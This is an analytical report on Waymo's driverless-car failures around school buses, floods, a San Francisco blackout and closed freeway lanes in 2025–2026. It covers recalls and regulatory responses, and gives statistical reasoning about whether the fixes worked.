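| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Hotfix on some cars | 5 | 2.9 |
| 17 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | Hotfix on all cars | 6 | 0.7 |

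The rate after the hotfix was about half the earlier rate. But the last period included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, when most school buses don't run, so the rate per school day fell by less and may hardly have fallen at all. Chance could also explain much of the change, since there were only six events. Waymo told FOX 7 in January that it had seen "material improvement", which may be true across its whole fleet, but the evidence from Austin was weak.

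In early December the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, had offered to help Waymo by lending it a parking lot and some buses. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and for four hours district staff did whatever Waymo's team asked. Waymo said it used the session to collect data on various light patterns and conditions. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Waymo had "another two or three violations" after the session.

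Those violations are weak evidence of whether the data was useful, because they came within days or weeks, and engineers would first have had to add the data to the training set, retrain the software, test it and release it. Waymo was probably also working on a perception problem that the recall report did not describe. The report described cars that detected the bus but moved off because of a faulty priority. Recordings of light patterns would not fix that, but they would help a car that could not reliably detect whether the bus's signals were on.

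Four hours in a parking lot also yields only a small sample. It can include different makes of bus with their lights flashing, but not a bus half hidden by traffic or seen from a driveway at an awkward angle, as in Atlanta.

### The remote assistant's answer

The violation on 12 January had a different cause. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, published a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

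Shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

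Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Four of those drivers had already gone by when the assistant replied, while the Waymo car was still waiting. A record of violations would list this event alongside those of the autumn, but the November hotfix could not have prevented it, because the car was correctly waiting until the human assistant told it, in effect, that it didn't need to.

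The NTSB has not said what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong. A wrong "No" is more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it lets the car drive past children instead of making it wait a little longer behind a bus that isn't loading. Since the system can overrule an assistant, it could in principle require stronger evidence, such as a second opinion, before moving than before staying stopped. A month earlier, in its December request, NHTSA had asked for the criteria by which the system or an assistant decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus.

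The NTSB's investigation also covers the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Waymo and Austin ISD are parties to the investigation. The board has not yet determined a probable cause, and it intends to issue recommendations.

### Comparing the cars with human drivers

By mid-January, Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 citations that school year for passing stopped school buses. Waymo had received 24 of them, about one in 300. This doesn't show that its cars are safer than human drivers around buses, because they are also a small part of the city's traffic. If they accounted for fewer than one in 300 encounters with stopped buses, they were cited at a higher rate than average.

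Pickford acknowledged that 24 looked like "a small drop in the bucket", but pointed out that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because a fleet meets far more school buses than one driver does, so it will collect repeat citations even if each car rarely offends. But Pickford's complaint is partly fair, because developers present shared learning as one of the main advantages of a driverless fleet. A mistake by one car should lead to a correction in all of them, yet Waymo kept receiving citations in Austin for months.

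Waymo answered that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. It also said in the recall report that the cars' sensors kept scanning for people while passing a bus, and told KXAN that the cars had moved cautiously with nobody in their path. This is a reasonable argument that a Waymo car passing a bus is less dangerous than a distracted driver doing the same, but it doesn't justify passing the bus. Drivers have to wait because a child may step out from behind or in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see the child in time.

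Waymo's cars and human drivers should be compared by their number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Austin's citation counts can't show which of the two passes buses more often, because they don't include the number of encounters. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The comparison would also need a similar figure for human drivers.

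### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the hotfix, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026), almost three-quarters of the vehicles the company owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

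NHTSA said it opened the probe because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

This shows that the violations continued, and on a larger scale than the handful in Austin might suggest, since NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents". The fix may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the period after it was much longer than the period before it and the fleet was growing. Suppose the regression was active for nine school weeks before the fix and NHTSA's count covers 24 school weeks after it. Even if the number of incidents per week fell by 60%, slightly more than half would still have come after the fix. If the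 fleet's weekly mileage also doubled, from two million to four million, incidents per mile would have fallen by 80%.

Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can do this calculation with real numbers, because the agency's public summary marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. The summary's only figure is eight citations from Austin, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The Austin school district's own count is much higher, and it is unclear why. Atlanta's public schools recorded another six violations, according to Claims Journal.

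Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". If that is correct, it is fairly strong evidence of progress, at least in Austin. At the rate seen in December and early January, the district's cameras would have recorded about 14 more violations in 20 weeks of school, so recording none by chance would be very unlikely. The claim is weaker evidence of progress in other cities, because a car that passes a stopped bus receives no citation if no camera or police officer is nearby, as happened on 22 September 2025.

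NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply could both be true. Many of the later incidents may have happened between November and March, before further updates or better remote assistance reduced their number. In that case, the cars would have kept passing stopped school buses for about four months with a remedy that Waymo had already reported as complete.

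## Floods and a blackout: when many cars meet the same problem

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in different places and on different days, but a storm or power cut can put hundreds of cars in the same difficulty within an hour. Their exposure is correlated, meaning that if one car meets the problem, others nearby probably will too. This matters even if each car handles the problem fairly well, because they all share a limited number of remote assistants, recovery crews and telephone lines.

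### How a surge overwhelms the remote staff

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). The company doesn't publish how often the cars ask for help. Suppose each car asks once every two hours and each answer takes an assistant one minute. The fleet then sends 25 requests a minute, which keeps about 25 assistants busy. If the cars ask independently, the number of busy assistants typically varies by √25, or 5. Seventy is 45 above the average, nine times the typical variation, so the company would practically never run out of assistants.

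Now suppose that a power cut affects an area containing 800 of the cars, and that each of these asks for help after every five minutes of driving. The other 2,200 cars still occupy about 18 assistants, which leaves 52 for the blackout. They can answer 52 requests a minute, but the 800 cars would send about 133 a minute if none of them had to wait. A queue builds up until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 52 requests a minute. The result depends on what the company does about it:

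| Response to the blackout | Time a car stands still per request | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 minutes | 540 |
| Twice as many assistants | 1.6 minutes | 190 |
| Cars ask a quarter as often | 1 minute | 38 |

Reducing how often the cars request help works better than doubling the staff, and it avoids paying 70 more people who would have little to do on an ordinary day.

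A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days will become less prepared for a blackout as its fleet grows. If cars asked for help independently of one another, a fleet four times as large would keep 100 assistants busy, give or take 10, so a staff of 150 would seem generous. The company would have about half as many assistants per car as before, yet a blackout in the same area might catch 3,200 cars instead of 800.

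### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests backed up and some cars blocked the streets while they waited.

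Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. San Francisco's records are in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
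| 12 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power, and city dispatchers start calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
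| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo cautioned that the 1,593 stops include some in ordinary congestion.

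A staff of 70 should have been able to handle 7,000 crossings. If every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, they could have answered them all in under two hours. So the requests must have been heavily concentrated in the early evening, the answers must have taken much longer than a minute, or fewer assistants must have been available than the February figure suggests. The surge began at about sunset, and the cars' software may have had lower confidence on unlit streets, although Waymo has not given this as a reason.

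The city's evidence also fills gaps in Waymo's account. Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours, but by mid-afternoon firefighters had moved one car and dispatchers were calling the hotline. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had records of at least four. SFMTA counted 42 separate incidents that day, up from six on the previous Saturday, and believes many more went unrecorded because its staff were busy with the emergency.

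Waymo's hotline failed along with its cars during the December blackout. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline had already failed in a much smaller emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

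Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and the empty cars still had to park or drive back to a depot, presumably past some of the same dark signals. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its filing, Waymo attributes the suspension to street conditions and does not mention the call.

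### What the critics said

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives said the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported. That helps explain the delay, but Waymo also had its own evidence, since it could see how quickly requests were arriving.

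Missy Cummings objected to treating the blackout as an edge case, because "California loses power all the time". She is right that it was foreseeable. Blackouts are rare only in the sense that a given car is unlikely to be in one on a given day, which is the wrong measure for an event that affects 829 cars at once.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wondered whether Waymo had a good way to sort and assign requests for help when there were more than its staff could handle. A poor system can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. Some of the stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so the order in which assistants answered them mattered. A system that treats each car as a separate case can't easily find the one car that has to move before the others can. Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits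 for help should count as Level 4, which should need no human on standby.

### Koopman's conditions for remote assistance

Koopman argues that remote assistance is safe only if four conditions hold. The car has to detect when it needs help. The assistant has to understand the scene, including anything important that happened before the car requested help. The assistant also needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Finally, assistants have to make very few mistakes, because the car often cannot detect a wrong answer.

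Koopman's main worry about the car's judgement is over-confidence, but in the blackout the cars seem to have requested checks too often. Waymo has since set its cars to cross dark signals in a large outage without requesting a check, which suggests that many of the checks were unnecessary. Each car's request is based only on its own uncertainty, but in a surge every extra request also delays the other cars in the queue. A level of caution that suits one car can therefore be much too high for 800 cars.

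There is no public evidence that assistants misunderstood individual junctions, but the company as a whole was slower to understand what was happening across the city. It later listed an automatic alarm for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals among its improvements, which suggests it had no such alarm at the time.

The condition of time and control clearly wasn't met. Koopman thinks an assistant may need tens of seconds or more to understand a complicated scene, and in the blackout the cars had to wait before anyone looked. Even prompt advice wouldn't have helped a car surrounded by other stopped cars.

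It is unclear how many wrong answers assistants gave that evening. People working through a backlog probably make more mistakes than usual, and a single wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin three weeks later. All seven companies in the Senate inquiry said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office doubts this because of the Austin case.

### What Waymo changed after the blackout

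Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, said that in a large outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to rank urgent problems.

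Reducing the number of questions is the most effective remedy in the calculation above, so the main change makes sense. But it also removes a check that Waymo used to think necessary. If assistants had nearly always answered that the car could go, removing the check loses little. Waymo could show whether this was so by publishing how often assistants told a car to wait. The cars will also have to recognise for themselves the junctions where a police officer is directing traffic, as officers did that night.

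The change also applies only to dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might need help with rubble, crowds or closed bridges, and the same assistants would have to handle every request. Koopman wants companies to plan for such events and hold mock disaster drills with city officials. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to a company's fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. The city's position is stronger, because the delayed ambulance was a safety problem and a larger fleet could delay several.

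The city can't check Waymo's progress very well, though. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company refused to give the commission the number of stoppages, calling it confidential, and that its lawyer said cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo released the number three weeks later. At the March hearing it declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many assistants it had for each car, or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

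### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood carried it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). If the car had been carrying a passenger, the accident could easily have been fatal.

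Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a lane that was possibly too flooded to drive through. The company did not explain why. Perhaps its engineers did not want cars to stop on a fast road for what might be a shallow puddle. Deep and shallow water can look much the same from above, and a car that stopped for all standing water would block traffic whenever it rained hard.

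The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, the company narrowed the cars' ODD, or approved operating conditions, using weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where a fast road was likely to flood. This was meant to keep cars from reaching deep water. The recall report describes no change to what a car does once it gets there, although some news reports called the remedy a software patch for the flooding fault.

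This approach was fast because engineers don't have to understand a fault fully before they keep cars away from the conditions that trigger it. Waymo applied the restrictions to every affected car on the day of the accident, whereas its school-bus hotfix had taken weeks. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

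### How the restrictions failed in Atlanta

One month later, on 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. An empty Waymo car got stuck in Midtown and needed recovery. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC) that the flood had delayed "a handful" of others.

One of the others was carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, whose 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. Her car first tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church parking lot. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for several minutes, and then drove out on its own. It finally got stuck under a bridge, where it had taken the lane with more water although cars were moving more easily in the other lane. Knudsen said that a remote agent had to reverse the car out of the parking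 lot and out of the water under the bridge.

The lack of an official warning explains only part of this failure. Waymo said government alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring, so its other inputs must also have missed the flood or reacted too late. The restrictions were also aimed at faster roads rather than places like a church parking lot.

Knudsen's journey suggests that the recall also described the problem too narrowly. In San Antonio the car detected the water but made a bad decision. A car that enters a flood at normal speed has probably either failed to detect the water or badly misjudged its depth. A final remedy that only made cars stop for floodwater they had detected would not have helped Knudsen. Waymo seemed to accept this, since it promised to improve how its cars detect flash floods as well as its planning for extreme weather.

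By 21 May Waymo had paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*. San Antonio had been without service since late April. After restrictions on particular roads and times had failed, the company extended the same remedy to whole cities.

A commenter on Koopman's essay, drawing on experience in aviation, suggested that for every Waymo car stuck in a flood, several others had probably driven through shallower water without trouble. If so, the company had useful warnings in its records before April. Engineers could have searched for those crossings and asked how much deeper the water needed to be to stop the car.

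### Later storms and the missing remedy

Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy since then, but its behaviour in later storms suggests some progress. Before heavy rain reached San Francisco on 18 November, the company had been tracking the storm and had reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). It paused the service at about 11 a.m., but by then one car had broken down in the south-east of the city. Another had stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few lanes that drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*).

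The Oak Street car at least stopped, unlike the one in San Antonio. This is weak evidence that the new software responds better, because it is one case and the recalled fault concerned faster roads, so the old software might also have stopped on Oak Street. A human driver would probably have gone around the water in the open lane, as other drivers were trying to do.

Five days later, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, Waymo stopped service in San Francisco before the rain arrived. More storms and exceptionally high tides were forecast, and *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the pause would last indefinitely. During the blackout, the company had taken nearly an hour to suspend service after requests surged.

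### When keeping cars off the road is a good answer

Narrowing the ODD works well if the hazard gives enough warning. Forecasters can often predict a large winter storm days ahead, which leaves time to send every car home. The flood in Atlanta arrived before the official warning, and the substation fire in San Francisco came without warning. The AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and got no answer. Weather controls can't help with such a flood, so the cars still need to recognise deep water and avoid it.

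A company also can't exclude conditions that nobody has thought of. The recall report refers to "additional" weather restrictions, so Waymo already had some before the San Antonio accident, but it didn't know how far they needed to extend. In that position, it is sensible to exclude far more than seems necessary at first and relax the restrictions as engineers learn more. In April, Waymo instead chose fairly precise restrictions and had to extend them after they failed.

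Pausing the cars also gives up some safety. At the mileage per car that Waymo reported in February, San Francisco's roughly 1,000 cars would drive about 190,000 miles a day. If human drivers covered that distance instead, there would be about 0.6 more injury crashes a day, based on the average rates in Waymo's crash record. This is a rough estimate, since many people stay at home in a storm and the average rates may not hold in heavy rain. But it suggests that pausing service across a city for weeks to prevent a rare accident could lead to more injuries than it prevents, while a pause of a day or two during a dangerous storm is probably worthwhile.

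Heavy rain is routine in cities such as Atlanta and San Antonio, so a service that stops for every serious storm is also unreliable there. That matters little while most people have other ways to travel. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have urged planners to consider what happens if a city comes to depend on driverless cars, because a pause would then take away many people's transport at once, possibly just when they needed to leave.

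## Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026

Road crews mark closed freeway lanes with signs and cones, and they plan many closures in advance. Still, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times between April and November 2026. As with the floods, Waymo's quickest remedy was to narrow the cars' ODD, this time by keeping them off freeways. It let them return twice, and both times more of them drove into closed lanes.

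Waymo began offering freeway service to the public in November 2025, after its cars had driven on California's freeways for years, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

### Thirteen entries in April and May

Waymo described the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six events the next day. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including improvements to how the cars got information about closures and responded to them.

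On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an area where crews were working. *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026) describes a ride that month on Highway 101 by Elliot Slade, who may have been in one of them. He said his car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and "sped up straight away", despite signs and lights. Waymo has not explained the acceleration. A closed lane is usually empty, so software that has missed the closure may treat it as a clear road.

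The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and the company reported it on 12 June, according to an acknowledgement letter from NHTSA (2026). Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the fifth-generation system and could drive on freeways without a human driver.

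The cars received new software between 16 and 29 June, and Waymo began returning them to freeways on 25 June. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, dates the full return to late July and early August in California and Arizona.

Waymo's internal process was faster when several cars had failed together. The committee met within a day of both the 19 April and 18 May entries, but it began to review the single entry on 11 April only after five more cars had made the same mistake.

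### Two causes that need different fixes

Waymo gave two causes for the defect. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The report joins these causes with "and/or" and does not give the number of cars affected by each.

When a car fails to recognise a closure, engineers can train the software on more examples, including simulated work zones. They can also give the car a list of planned closures, so that it depends less on what its sensors detect. A list would have been the most direct remedy in Phoenix, where the closures were planned, but it would not help with a lane that police close after a crash.

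Engineers have to change how the software ranks the danger of entering a closed lane against other hazards, because more pictures of cones won't help a car that has already recognised the closure. Waymo hasn't said what the other hazards were, but suppose a truck drifts towards the car while the lane on its other side is empty and coned off. Moving into the closed lane avoids the truck but may endanger a road worker, whereas braking might avoid both dangers.

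The two fixes also affect each other. Giving closures a higher priority makes false alarms more dangerous, because a car that wrongly detects a closure may brake hard in fast traffic. A recognition failure can also hide a priority failure, because if a car never detects the cones, engineers can't tell whether it would have stayed out of the closed lane. After they improve its recognition, it may detect the next set of cones and still drive through them.

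Waymo's June update addressed both causes. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Separately, the company improved how it identified planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had already entered one. These additions were sensible because no fix will keep every car out of closed lanes. But a car slows down only if it detects a possible construction zone, so this change would help least when a car had missed the closure completely.

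This was the third Waymo recall in about six months in which cars could detect a reason to stop or keep out but kept driving. The other two involved school buses and floods. The software may have a general weakness in ranking competing aims, but three short descriptions are weak evidence for that.

### More entries in the autumn

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the company's next recall documents, cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Some of the cars had Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, so the problem was probably not limited to the older equipment.

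In May, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes seven times in one day, so the company restricted freeway driving the next day. In the autumn, eight entries over five weeks led to a software update on 6 November, while the cars kept using freeways. Waymo designed the update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which suggests that it kept cars away from closures rather than improving their ability to detect closures.

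On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones. They were almost certainly the three that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, an incident that California's DMV cited soon afterwards. Motor1's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, before the update, but 9 November is more likely because it comes from the recall documents and agrees with other reports. Even so, public accounts don't show whether all three cars had the update by then. The same uncertainty arose over the school-bus violations in Austin during the November 2025 rollout.

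Another Waymo car had trouble with a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Officers were running this one so that others could clear debris. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the Waymo car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that it used its turn signal.

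### California's ban and two more recalls

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, but the public did not learn of this until 17 November. A DMV spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The DMV also cited the traffic break. It pointed out that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May entries.

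Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Service on other streets continued. KQED described the California order as covering testing as well as passenger service, but Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with specialists in the cars, so the order presumably covers only driverless testing.

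On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The California DMV has not said when they might return to freeways there. It first wants Waymo to show that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

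The other recall concerns junctions where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, so this recall, like the school-bus one, was a formal notice of a change it had already made.

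Waymo describes both recalls as voluntary and as "standard steps" in how it refines its technology. It also says the closed-lane events, which it called "largely isolated incidents", caused no collisions or injuries. The pause can fairly be called voluntary outside California, where the DMV had no authority, but in California the ban came before the pause.

The absence of crashes is only slightly reassuring. If a quarter of entries into closed lanes normally ended in a crash, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none in the eleven autumn entries. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes doesn't settle the matter either, because the analysis behind it leaves out freeways. The DMV had the stronger case because the danger was to people working on foot near fast traffic, and Waymo had already tried to fix the problem more than once.

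### One failure or several

News reports often treat these events as a single problem with construction zones. The cars actually faced quite different situations:

| Event | What the car had to interpret | What seems to have gone wrong | Would better recognition of cones help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six entries in Phoenix, April | Signs closing a ramp | The cars did not recognise the closure | Probably not |
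| Seven entries in the Bay Area, May | Cones beside an open lane | Recognition, priority or both | In some cases |
| Eleven entries, October and November | Closed lanes, with cones in at least three cases | Recognition, avoidance or both | In some cases |
| Traffic break on Interstate 280 | Patrol cars holding back traffic | The car looked for a way past | No |
| Collision at a junction | An officer whom something briefly hid | The car stopped following the officer's directions | No |

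All five rows in the table involve temporary instructions that override the permanent layout or the usual rules. That shared problem is far too broad for one fix, because it includes at least three failures that need different work: failing to detect a closure, giving it too low a priority, and failing to retain an instruction once the person giving it is out of sight.

Hogan expects engineers to solve such problems as they come up, "recall by recall", which is Koopman's drive/fail/fix cycle. How quickly this works for lane closures depends on whether one fix covers most of them or each unusual arrangement of signs, cones and trucks needs its own. Repeated entries into closed lanes aren't enough to tell which is true, because they could also happen if a fix for a single fault didn't work.

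Waymo's recordings could help explain why its cars entered closed freeway lanes. Engineers can load the approach to a closed lane into a simulator and give the software the correct information that the lane is closed. If the simulated car now stays out, the software originally failed to recognize the closure. If it still enters, the software gives something else priority over staying out of a closed lane. The test has to be closed-loop, meaning that the simulation responds to the car's actions, because a car that stays out of the lane will take a different path from the recorded one.

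A second test is to run the spring recordings through the software the cars used in October. If the simulated cars enter the closed lanes again, either the June fix never worked or a later release undid it. Running the June software on the same recordings would show which. If the simulated cars stay out every time with the October software, the autumn entries were probably new failures that the June fix didn't cover.

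The published accounts of the recalls include no entries into closed lanes in August or September, after Waymo's full return to freeways, and then eight in the 37 days to 6 November. If the daily risk had been constant and each entry independent, the chance of all eight falling in the last 37 of the 98 days from 1 August would be about 1 in 2,400. But several cars can drive into the same closure, as happened at Burlingame. If the eight entries came from only three closures, the chance would be about 5%.

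So something may have changed around the beginning of October. The cars may have been driving more on freeways, or a new software release may have introduced a regression. Waymo could check this by calculating entries per closure encountered for each software version. Outsiders can't, because neither the June recall report nor the published accounts of the November one give the number of closures encountered.

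### How many clean encounters would show that a fix worked

Suppose that before a fix, cars enter a closed lane once in every 10,000 encounters with a closure. This rate is invented. By the rule of three, the fleet would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Shorter clean runs are weak evidence:

| Encounters in a row | Chance of no entries if the fix did nothing | If it halved the rate | If it cut the rate by 90% |
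|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 22% | 74% |

Showing that a fix had removed 90% of the risk would take about 300,000 encounters without an entry. A useful fix can also fail the test. One that halved the rate would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without an entry. The three entries on 9 November show that the update three days earlier wasn't enough, but for the same reason they don't prove that it was useless.

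If the fleet met 200 closures a day, another invented figure, it would take 150 days to reach 30,000 encounters. The autumn entries began around 1 October, about 61 days after Waymo's full return to freeways. At 200 a day, the cars would have met about 12,200 closures by then, and there would have been a 30% chance of a clean record even if the fix did nothing.

These figures are too optimistic because they are calculated as if every encounter were a separate test. If 20 Waymo cars pass each closure on average, 30,000 encounters include only 1,500 different closures. Cars with the same software will probably all handle a given closure the same way. The rule of three then shows only that fewer than about one closure in 500 has a layout that causes trouble, and several cars could get into trouble at a single such closure.

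Counting the encounters is also difficult. A car that fails to recognise a closure may not log it, so a count based on the cars' own detections will leave out many of the encounters that matter most. Waymo could instead compare its cars' routes with highway agencies' records of planned closures, but it would still need another source for unplanned ones.

Engineers would get results faster by counting near misses. If cars leave a closing lane dangerously late once in every 100 encounters, engineers need only a few hundred encounters to see a large improvement. But this measure works only for cars that eventually detect the closure, because a car that never detects it drives in without a near miss first.

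The ban makes the evidence harder to collect, because Waymo's cars in California can now use freeways only with a specialist on board, and presumably far fewer cars have one. If these cars met 20 closures a day, they would need more than four years to reach 30,000. Engineers would also need a simulator to continue any drive that a specialist cut short.

The DMV will therefore almost certainly have to decide on other evidence, such as simulations, closed-course tests and replays of the 24 known entries. These can show that Waymo has fixed the faults it knows about, but they are weaker evidence of how its cars will handle closures that look different. Maxwell notes that the DMV's rules allow it to limit fleet size, so it could let a few cars back onto freeways first and require Waymo to pull them all off after a single entry. That would not prove any sooner that a fix works, but it would reduce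 the chance that seven cars drive through the same cones before anyone stops them.

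## Using fleet data to find and fix failures

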